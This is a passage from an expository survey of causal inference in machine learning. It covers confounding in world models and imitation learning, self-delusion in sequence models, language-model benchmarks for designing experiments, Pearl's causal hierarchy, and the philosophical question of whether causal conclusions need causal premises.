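The videos also don't record the actions. A second model has to infer them, for example by estimating what movement leads from one frame to the next, and its estimate may be wrong about details that are hard to see, such as the force of a grip. Yu and colleagues argue that the effects of actions are then generally not identifiable, even if researchers can return the environment to the same starting state and try again. Because the trial tests both models together, if the robot drops the cup, the video model may have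 made a wrong prediction, or the second model may have translated the video into the wrong movement.

Confounding is easier to remove in simulators and in many tabletop robot experiments, where the log can contain both the exact commands and all the information the controller used. Conditioning on a log like this is enough to remove it, although the robot must still have tried the relevant actions.

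### Demonstrations with deliberate randomness

Researchers who control the recorded agents can make the data more informative by adding random actions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this in simulations of agents that have to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow corridor. The agents acted at random with probability σ and otherwise followed an expert policy.

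As σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, the world models became much better at predicting what would happen under an adversarial policy unlike the demonstrations. In one task, the error fell by up to two orders of magnitude. Ghosh also gave some of the models a causal graph estimated from the same data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions, but the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same σ, because the randomness had improved both the graphs and the predictions. The graphs did help in some harder cases, such as when agents could see only part of the environment.

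Ghosh attributes the improvement to breaking the link between the agents' hidden intentions and their actions. But random actions also fill gaps in the data's coverage, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Ghosh assumes that intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions. If so, hidden intentions would not confound a model given the full state and every agent's actions, and better coverage may explain much of the gain.

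Randomness helped less when the environment changed. The median error on rearranged layouts was 1.9 times the error on the original layout at the lowest σ and 5.3 times at the highest. This ratio may have risen partly because the error on the original layout was smaller, but random moves in one corridor also provide little information about a corridor of a different shape. Random actions can disrupt the cooperation the model is meant to learn from, and Ghosh advises against adding them uniformly to real robots without a separate safety system.

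### Tests that branch from one state

The most direct check is to return an environment to the same state several times, take a different action each time, and compare the results with the model's predictions. Yu and colleagues propose basing evaluations of world models on such comparisons. A model passes if it correctly predicts how outcomes differ between actions, such as which grip lifts a cup, even if its videos look poor.

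They also recommend a test in which a planner searches for the plan the model scores highest, and researchers then carry out that plan. The exploitability gap is the predicted value minus the real value. In the bear example it is 1 − (−1) = 2. Comparing the model with records of the old policy would give a gap of zero, because the old policy never hugs a real bear.

Such tests are rare. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers that use world models to evaluate or improve decisions, or to generate training data. About a dozen checked whether the model ranked a fixed set of policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. Many reported only how closely the predicted videos matched recorded ones and how well the final policy performed, so it is unclear how much the world model itself contributed.

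Branching is easy in a simulator, but a real table can only be reset approximately, and each trial takes time. For real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest that a minimal test include a few tabletop tasks with matched starting positions, three to five policies of clearly different quality, and a check of whether the plans the model rates highest work when the robot carries them out. They have not yet tried this, and they acknowledge that such a small test could miss failures that a larger search would find.

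Even a few branches would show that the bear model is wrong. It predicts that hugging earns 1 more than running away in every encounter, but when the bear is real, hugging earns 3 less.

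## Imitators and language models that learn by watching

An imitator predicts the action itself, rather than what follows it as a world model does. It learns from records what an expert does in each situation, then acts in the expert's place. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the learning as an ordinary prediction problem. The records are again passive data, and two policies that fit them equally well can behave very differently once they are in control.

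### A car that brakes when the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine training two copies of a neural network to imitate a driver. Model A's input is images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. Model B's input is the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the driver's recorded actions with little error, but only model B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

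For example, suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and once every 100 seconds the driver brakes for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. The light follows the brake with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" then differs from the driver's action in only two of every 1,000 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. The rule "brake if there is a pedestrian" differs in three if the imitator misses the pedestrian in a tenth of the 30 frames where one appears, so the light rule fits better.

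When the first rule controls the car, the car sets off with the light off, so the rule doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never stops for a pedestrian. The second rule nearly always brakes within two frames of a pedestrian appearing.

In the records, the driver's previous action affected both the light and the driver's next action, since braking lasts for many frames. Held-out records of the same driver contain the same correlation, so testing on them doesn't reveal the mistake. The correlation disappears when the policy's own actions control the light. A policy that drives well has to match the driver's behavior under do(light on), and the driver would ignore the light.

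De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. All the policies had almost no error on held-out records, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In the video game Pong, the extra input improved the fit to held-out records but lowered the score in play.

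They also cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and co-authors on driving in a realistic video game, where some policies received the car's recent path as an extra input:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The margins on the collision counts are wide (± 5.7 and ± 2.6), but the policy with less information did better on all three driving measures.

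### Finding the inputs that the expert used

If a policy has n separate inputs, each may or may not influence the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all, by hiding a random subset of the inputs at each training step. To choose among the subsets, they use one of two kinds of intervention:

- **Acting.** They run the policies for different subsets and record the total reward of each run. A linear regression on these rewards estimates how much each input helps or hurts, which avoids trying all 2ⁿ subsets.
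- **Asking.** They find situations where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.

On two simple control tasks, acting identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. It also improved the policies on all three video games. Asking worked on the control tasks too, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the imitator gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But asking did not help on the video games, perhaps because agreement with the expert does not perfectly predict reward. Acting has a drawback outside a simulator, because it requires running the bad policies in the real world.

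The PC algorithm can't identify the inputs the expert uses from the records, because the records violate faithfulness. In one of the control tasks, a car on a hill, the car's previous state and the previous action exactly determine its current position and speed. Once those earlier values are held fixed, position and speed add no information about the expert's next action, so PC would exclude both as causes even though the expert relies on them. The extra independence comes from a deterministic mechanism rather than from effects that cancel, and such mechanisms are common in machines and simulators.

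### A prize, a frog and a model's own choice

The brake light can mislead an imitator that sees everything the expert sees. A different problem arises when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, but the expert knows where it is and always opens the right one. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

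The model predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts the prize. But suppose the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and then processes this choice as if the expert had made it. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

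The model would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention. As in the truncated product formula, this removes the factor P(a | θ), so the choice provides no evidence about θ:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = ½
P(prize | do(a=1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a=1) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

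What turns up in the box, o, still counts as evidence, and the update after seeing it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

If the model finds a frog in box 1, the probability that the prize was there falls to zero. The deluded model can't compute an updated probability in this case, because it gave the frog a probability of zero and Bayes' rule requires dividing by that probability.

The location of the prize is a confounder, like the kind of bear in the forest. For a model that makes a series of choices, each error also affects the next choice. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator starts by trying machine 3. Its initial probability that machine 3 is the best is 0.20, and these are the probabilities afterwards:

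| Result | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Machine pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

After choosing a machine, the deluded imitator ends up more likely to choose it again, even if the machine pays nothing. Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of imitator three times for 20 rounds. Across the last five rounds of all three runs, the deluded imitators chose the best machine 5 times out of 15, all in the same run, and the others chose it 14 times out of 15.

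A language model's own words become part of its input in the same form as the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that happens to say cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a person writes this, it is evidence about the menu, because the person has probably seen it. A model that gives its own sentence the same weight may keep bringing up cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when what the expert being imitated knew is already clear from the rest of the text.

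### What the records leave out

Researchers can train an imitator to update correctly by letting it choose a box and then asking the expert which box they would have opened. The training penalises the imitator for giving the expert's choice a low probability, but the episode continues from the imitator's own choice. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

This method requires an expert who is present. If a recorded expert opened box 2 and the imitator picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what was in box 1. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 first would mislead the imitator, because the prize was in box 1 in every such recording. More recordings don't help, so researchers need to make assumptions about what the expert knew.

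Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give assumptions under which a fixed set of records is enough. In their example, a program learns to price airline tickets from past prices. The pricing staff know about seasonal events that are missing from the records. Operating costs also move prices, but the staff don't know the current costs when they set their margin. The program should respond to the seasonal events, as far as it can infer them from past prices, and ignore the effect of operating costs.

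Shao and colleagues assume that the unknown costs are simply added to the price and that their effects are independent of those k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrument, like the random assignment in the cholestyramine trial, because it affects the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. The imitator looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[action − π(history up to now) | history up to k steps ago] = 0.

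This gives the closest match to the expert possible from the history alone. If k is large, the old history predicts the present poorly, so the instrument is weak. Shao and colleagues note that without an assumption such as additive noise, the records can only bound the expert's policy.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

An imitator can learn more from records that show someone experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an imitator on records of an expert who faced a new causal system of five variables, A to E, in every episode. The expert set each variable in turn and saw what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the training systems.

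In the test, the imitator ran its own experiments on systems where E depended mainly on D, and it earned close to the highest possible reward. Its actions matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with passive observation of the new system, the imitator did much worse. It also did poorly on new graphs when its training records covered only 195 different graphs instead of the original 1,277.

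These results are compatible with the earlier ones on passive data. The imitator chose none of the actions in its training records, but the records contained interventions and their results. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Similarly, someone who reads a report of a randomised trial learns from randomised data without having run the trial. The imitator learned a procedure from its training, then got the graph of a new system from its own experiments.

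The records also avoided the two-box problem, because the expert had to find out how each system worked. If the expert in the box example had opened a box at random to look for the prize, P(a | θ) would have been 1/2 for both values of θ, so treating the choice as evidence would have done no harm.

Explanations can supply causal information that actions and rewards lack. In one task, the rewarded object in training was unusual in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Some imitators also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. In a test where a different object was unusual in each feature, they chose the one with the unusual shape. Imitators trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture. An imitator would presumably follow a wrong explanation just as readily.

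Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four examples of someone experimenting to find which feature earned a reward. The answer was always one of two features in the examples and the third feature in the test. Chinchilla handled the new feature well only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts, so the result shows only what the model could do with good examples.

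### Reasoning about causes or repeating what people wrote

Critics doubt that learning from text can go this far. Lampinen and colleagues quote Pearl, who argued that a system that only optimises some property of its data remains limited to associations. They also discuss Moritz Willig and co-authors, who called language models "causal parrots". On this view, a model can reproduce the claim that smoking causes cancer because people have written it, but can't infer a causal relation that nobody has described.

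In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) restate the argument that next-word prediction captures P(Y | X), while acting requires P(Y | do(X)). They compared language models with agents trained inside a simulator of a new strategy game. The agents won about 79% of their games, and the language models won 11%. This is weak evidence about causal reasoning, because the agents had practised the game and the language models had only its written rules.

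*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) treats knowledge taken from text as an advantage. Human experimenters learn from books how things tend to affect one another, which helps them decide what to test. A language model can use what it has read in the same way.

Tests on systems that nobody has written about can show whether language models do more than repeat what they have read. But these tests can't show that reading alone is enough to give models that ability, because developers usually train current models further, often with feedback on the models' own actions.

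### Interpreting experiments and designing them

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents simulated systems whose variables were named with random strings. Each agent had to find the direct causes of an outcome Y with a limited budget for observations and experiments. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, raising X₁ changes Y, so a simple experiment makes X₁ look like a direct cause. A controlled experiment changes X₁ while holding X₂ fixed, and Y doesn't change.

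When Liu and colleagues supplied data from controlled experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. It could not have recalled these answers from text, which counts against the strongest version of the parrot argument. It was right in 9 of 15 when given the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free, although it could have obtained better data.

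The agents were much worse at designing experiments. A budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because the agent tested more variables. The mistakes that remained were of a different kind:

| Share of errors | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 90% | 0% |
| Tested it without holding the others fixed | 6% | 81% |

Across 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to experimental design rather than interpretation. This figure is partly a result of the scoring, because an agent that never collects adequate evidence has no chance to make an interpretation error.

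Adding a written five-step procedure to the prompt got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done before. They then found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. Among three models that ran such experiments without the procedure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the other two scored 60% and 53%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a prompt can give a model the behaviour but not the capability. That seems too strong, since two of the three models given the procedure outscored two of the three that didn't need it.

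An agent can give a correct answer without having found the evidence for it. In one comparison of six models, the two weakest settled only 2% and 5% of the possible causes but still named the exact set of causes in 13% and 33% of systems. *CausaLab* (2026), a similar test, therefore scores an agent's causal hypothesis as well as its predictions.

### Repairing a system with misleading records

Liu and colleagues' systems had no hidden variables. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) added hidden causes and records distorted by selection. An agent reads a realistic report about, say, a greenhouse whose output has dropped, and has 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls to change. The names are realistic, but a program assigned the causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide. To succeed, the agent must recommend a fix that achieves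 at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and give a largely correct account of the causes.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in fewer than 4%, but it scored 96% on separate questions that already named the quantities to compare, so deciding what to test was again the harder part.

The two GPT-6 models tested a useful control in the right direction in almost 90% of systems, but tried a working fix in only about half. When they didn't, they were usually missing a second control or the right dose. Across all 12 models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

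In six of the systems, confounding gave the recorded correlation the opposite sign to the true effect, so an agent that trusted the records would turn the control the wrong way. GPT-6 Astra still found a working fix in 56% of its attempts on these systems, so it must often have relied on its experiments. The sample was small, with only three attempts per system.

However, good results on this test may not require much causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them. If explanations are not counted, the program fixed 51% of the systems and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. The program failed when a system had two independent causes or needed different treatments for different subgroups, and no language model fixed more than 6% of either kind of system.

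## The principle "no causes in, no causes out"

In the cases so far, observational data determined the effect of an action only when combined with a causal assumption, such as the order of the variables or the absence of a hidden common cause. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized this rule as "no causes in, no causes out" in her 1989 book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*.

Cartwright still gave statistics a role. In her account, a cause raises the probability of its effect when we hold the effect's other causes fixed, so anyone who applies this test must already know something about those other causes. In Cheryl's records, for example, migraines are equally common whether or not she eats bananas, among days with the same potassium level. If the deficiency makes her eat bananas, this means that bananas don't cause her migraines. If bananas caused the deficiency, the same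 frequencies would mean that they raise her risk of a migraine from 12% to 65%. Cheryl has to know which comes first before she can learn anything new from the frequencies.

Pearl uses the slogan more broadly. He wrote in his 2009 survey of the field that every causal conclusion must rest on a causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. Pearl (2018), in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, applies this to a reader's question about a food researcher who has measured carbohydrates, water and fibre but has never heard of fat or protein. Her regression for calories gives water a non-zero coefficient. The reader asked whether any method could discover from the data that water's true effect is zero.

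According to Pearl, no test that uses only the joint distribution of X and Y can show which variable is the cause. A model with the arrow reversed can match any such distribution, as with altitude and temperature.

Observation can still refute some causal assumptions, as it can refute an instrument. But assumptions that survive will have rivals that survive too.

Pearl calls an assumption statistical if it can be written in terms of the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal otherwise. This makes the principle true almost by definition, because any premise that goes beyond the joint distribution counts as causal. It is more useful to ask how much the data leave undetermined and how strong the extra premises have to be.

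### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of the principle in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their structural causal models have finitely many variables and no loops, but may include hidden common causes. Such a model can be used to answer questions at three levels, which Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining.

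In one example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive, as do 30% of the others. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who all happen to be resistant.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many treated patients survive? | 74%, compared with 32% of untreated patients |
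| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took the drug? | 25%, compared with 40% if nobody did |
| Imagining | How many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug? | 2% |

Someone who knows the whole model can calculate all three rows, but the causal hierarchy theorem concerns someone who knows only the answers at one level. For a given true model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as the true one at the lower level also does so at the higher level. According to the theorem, the levels almost never collapse. "Almost never" means that the models where a collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

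For the step from seeing to doing, the word "almost" is unnecessary. Every model has a rival that fits the same records and disagrees about some intervention. How to build the rival depends on the true model:

- **The variables affect one another, and the records show a dependence.** Let one hidden variable determine all the measured ones, as an undemanding job determined exercise and influenced sleep in the survey. No measured variable then affects any other.
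- **The dependence comes entirely from hidden causes.** Put the variables in any order and let each depend on the ones before it. The rival then contains effects that the true model lacks.
- **The variables are independent in the records.** The rival needs an effect that the records conceal.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the last case with a treatment and four equally large groups of patients:

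| Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes |

Half the treated patients recover, as do half the untreated, so the records look the same as they would if the treatment did nothing. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the patients in the last row need the treatment to recover and never take it.

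Experiments can sometimes reveal what would have happened to every individual had X been different, as when a coin toss determines X and Y copies X. But a small change to a model can usually alter these counterfactuals without changing the results of any experiment. In an example from *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), half the patients recover with or without a drug and the other half never recover. Suppose instead that 49% always recover, 49% never recover, 1% recover only with the drug, and 1% recover only without it. Every trial would still find a 50% recovery rate in both arms, but the drug now cures 1% of patients instead of none.

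The exceptions have measure zero, but they need not be rare in practice. They include fully deterministic systems, which engineers build on purpose. The defence of faithfulness has the same weakness, as the thermostat example showed.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It compares the true model with every other model of the same variables, and a causal graph excludes most of those rivals. A graph without latent confounders makes claims about interventions as well as independences. Two of these claims are:

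- Once someone has set all the parents of a variable, setting anything else makes no difference to it.
- A variable responds to its parents in the same way whether someone has set their values or merely observed them.

With these premises, the truncated product formula gives the effect of any intervention on the measured variables. Some effects remain identifiable even when the graph includes a hidden common cause, as in the front-door example of smoking and tar.

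The paper also states the corollary that answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. Read literally, this is too strong. Without any assumption about which way the arrows point, the exercise survey showed that the effect of exercise on sleep lies between −0.2 and 0.8. This rules out exercise raising the share of good sleepers by 90 percentage points, which answers a question about doing. The theorem allows partial answers like this one, because a level fails to collapse if even one of its questions can't be answered from a lower level.

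### What data can verify

Ibeling and Icard, who also helped prove the hierarchy theorem, ask whether data could ever verify an assumption strong enough to make the levels collapse. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis stays below a fixed limit at every sample size when it is false and approaches one when it is true.

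The hypothesis that two variables are dependent is verifiable in this sense, but the hypothesis that they are independent is not, because every independent distribution has slightly dependent ones arbitrarily close to it. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly had shown that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of distributions. A set is open if, for every distribution in it, all distributions close enough to that one are also in the set.

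Ibeling and Icard extend this result to experiments. They prove that the experimental results that would settle every counterfactual question form a meager set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets and contains no open set except the empty one. Therefore, even a researcher who could run every conceivable experiment could not verify any assumption that would let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments. The proof covers models with infinitely many variables, and the result holds even when the order of the variables is known.

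The step from seeing to doing needs no such proof, because the rival models fit every passive record equally well.

Algorithms such as PC start from independences, which a sample can fail to reject but cannot verify.

### Whether causal discovery is a counterexample

In their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed how to infer causes from patterns of independence. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a simple example. Suppose anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. By this method, we can infer that anxiety and weight both cause high blood pressure. The inference uses no prior causal information about these three variables, so it seems to reach a causal conclusion without any causal premises.

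The usual reply is that the Markov condition and faithfulness are the causal premises. The Markov condition links correlations to causal connections, and faithfulness links the absence of a correlation to the absence of a connection. Pearl calls faithfulness a mild assumption "but still causal", and says the same of additive or non-Gaussian noise, because these assumptions concern how the data arose. Papineau's example also assumes that no common cause is missing. If social class influenced both anxiety and blood pressure, the correlations could be the same even if anxiety did no harm.

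Papineau accepts that such premises are necessary but thinks they deserve some trust. They are general principles rather than facts about a particular system, and rejecting them altogether would mean rejecting a large body of respected research in many fields. He admits that they have exceptions. Bread prices in London and water levels in Venice have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated without any causal link. Faithfulness also fails when causal effects cancel each other out.

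He also offers an explanation of why the principles usually work. On his theory, X causes Y if X comes before Y in a system of laws whose noise terms are independent. Suppose

blood pressure := weight + anxiety + noise,

where weight, anxiety and the noise are independent. If we rewrite the equations so that weight and anxiety each depend on blood pressure, the new noise terms are correlated with one another. Papineau takes the order with independent noise to be the causal one. The link from correlation to causal connection then follows for any variables that such laws cover, and faithfulness holds as a rule but not always. He once believed that causation was nothing more than a pattern of correlations, but he now rejects that view, partly because cancelling effects can hide a cause.

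Independent noise does not always single out one order, however. If all three variables are normally distributed and the terms on the right each have variance 1, these equations produce the same data:

weight := ⅓ × blood pressure + noise
anxiety := ½ × blood pressure − ½ × weight + noise.

Their noise terms are independent too, although blood pressure now comes first. Weight and anxiety remain uncorrelated because weight's direct effect on anxiety cancels the correlation that blood pressure creates between them. Papineau expects to rule out such rivals on other grounds, for example that they are not genuine laws or that they fail when we add more variables. He may be right, but an analyst with only these three variables would still need faithfulness to choose between the causal orders.

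The assumption that no common cause is missing is harder to defend as a general principle, because researchers have to judge it separately for each data set. Papineau notes that epidemiologists often think choosing variables carefully can justify it, while supporters of evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials.

In 1999 James Robins and Larry Wasserman raised a Bayesian objection to inferring causes in this way. They argued that the conclusion depends on how probable the analyst thought it beforehand that there was no confounding at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 records show a correlation of almost exactly zero between a treatment and an outcome. Compare two hypotheses:

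- The treatment has no effect and there is no confounding, so the true correlation is zero.
- Hidden causes are at work, and every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely.

The records favour the first hypothesis by a factor of about 80. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand will now be 99% sure that the treatment has no effect, but someone who gave the first hypothesis a chance of one in a thousand will now give it only 7%, and will think it more likely that an effect and some confounding nearly cancel. A hundred times as many records would raise the factor only to about 800.

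The consistency results discussed with the contraceptive pill do not answer this objection, because they don't show how many records are enough. The objection is most serious in fields such as epidemiology, where age, income and health influence nearly everything people do, so a complete absence of confounding is hard to believe. It is weaker if most pairs of variables in a system are unconnected.

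### Whether experiments escape the principle

Even a randomised trial, which provides data about interventions, needs a causal premise. It assumes that the assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment, and the small doses in the cholestyramine trial put that assumption in doubt.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* develops the problem through a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but now A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A, and tells him to try again without changing A. When he succeeds, she takes the result as proof that she was right.

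Sofia's prediction could not have failed. If B caused A, setting B to 5 would raise the mean of A from 0 to 2.5, but she would dismiss this result as another intervention on A.

Under her rule, an action counts as an intervention only if it changes the target variable in the intended way, leaves every other variable's response to its parents as it was, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. These conditions fix every factor of the truncated product formula. An action therefore meets them exactly when its result matches the model's prediction, so no result can count against the model.

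The paper then proves that the problem is not peculiar to this rule. It lists four requirements that a rule for classifying actions might be expected to meet:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
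4. An action that creates a dependence excluded by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four requirements is equivalent to Sofia's. Suppose a rule counts some action as intervention D. The result of the action fits the graph, by the fourth requirement, so some other intervention E, perhaps on many variables at once, would produce exactly that result in the model. The action then counts as E, by the first requirement, and it still counts as D when we add E to the list, by the third. The second requirement implies that the model makes the same prediction for D as for E, so its prediction for D was correct.

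To make a model refutable, then, researchers must give up one of the requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a model has a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease. In reality, total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and

heart disease := 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

In undisturbed data, each additional unit of total cholesterol is associated with half a unit more heart disease, so the model predicts that raising cholesterol by one unit will raise heart disease by half a unit. An experimenter then raises LDL alone by one unit, and heart disease rises by two units. Under Sofia's rule, a defender of the model can say that the experimenter also intervened on heart disease. A stricter rule, which gives up the second requirement, treats every action as an intervention on a single variable. Raising LDL then counts as an intervention on cholesterol alone, so the result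 refutes the model.

The stricter rule fails when the available actions change several things at once. We can adapt another of the paper's examples to the exercise survey. Suppose exercise improves sleep, but sleep doesn't affect exercise. Suppose also that every available way of making people sleep well gets 80% of them to exercise, and every available way of making them exercise disrupts their routine so that only half sleep well. Treating each action as an intervention on one variable would refute the true model and confirm the one with the arrow reversed.

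A third rule counts only the simplest way of bringing about a change as an intervention. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of them take up exercise to protect their hearts. The study then measures the combined effect of smoking and exercise. Smoking without taking up exercise is a simpler change, so only that would count as an intervention on smoking. It may still involve carrying a lighter and taking more breaks, because nobody can start smoking and change nothing else. The rule requires a measure of how complicated an action is, and people may disagree about that measure, as they do about which description of altitude and temperature is shortest.

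## What an agent must know to act well when conditions change

Agents are usually judged by their decisions, not by their answers to causal questions. An agent without a causal model can decide well using rules that happen to work, but only under a limited range of changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that if an agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes, an outsider can work out the environment's causal model from those decisions.

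The idea predates the proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often summarise as saying that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds in a fixed way to each state of the system, which could mean giving the same response to every state.

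### Regret, shifts and policy oracles

In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of its own.

A shift is a change to the environment. The basic kind, a local intervention, replaces a variable's value using a rule that depends only on that value. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 5 to it or turn every yes into a no. It cannot refer to other variables, because making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them, chosen at random with given probabilities.

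A policy oracle gives the agent's policy for each shift. It represents an agent that knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment, but she can't try out random decisions to see what happens.

The result requires that the decision not affect any variable that influences the utility, and that no single policy be best under every distribution of those variables. For almost all such tasks, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. The exceptions, which have measure zero, include tasks where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never alters the best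 decision.

### Reading a probability off a decision

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a firm employs the people in the exercise survey, and a program gives each of them a task every morning. A demanding task earns 1 if the person slept well and 0 otherwise. A routine task earns 0.6 either way. An outsider who knows these payoffs can find p, the share of people who would sleep well if everyone exercised, by questioning the program:

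1. Ask which task it would assign if everyone exercised. If it answers "demanding", p is at least 0.6.
2. Choose a second intervention that makes the routine task better, such as making everyone exercise and sleep badly.
3. Ask about mixtures in which the first intervention happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The demanding task now earns qp on average.
4. Vary q until the program switches tasks. At that point qp = 0.6, so p = 0.6/q.

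If the program answers "routine" in step 1, the second intervention should make everyone sleep well instead. The demanding task then earns qp + 1 − q, and the switch occurs where p = 1 − 0.4/q. An optimal program would give these answers:

| True model | Intervention | Better task | Switching point q | Share who sleep well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | everyone exercises | demanding | 0.75 | 0.8 |
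| X → Y | nobody exercises | routine | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Y → X | everyone exercises | routine | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Y → X | nobody exercises | routine | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The two shares differ only if exercise affects sleep. Each answer is just "demanding" or "routine", but ten questions that each halve the remaining range locate q to within about 0.001.

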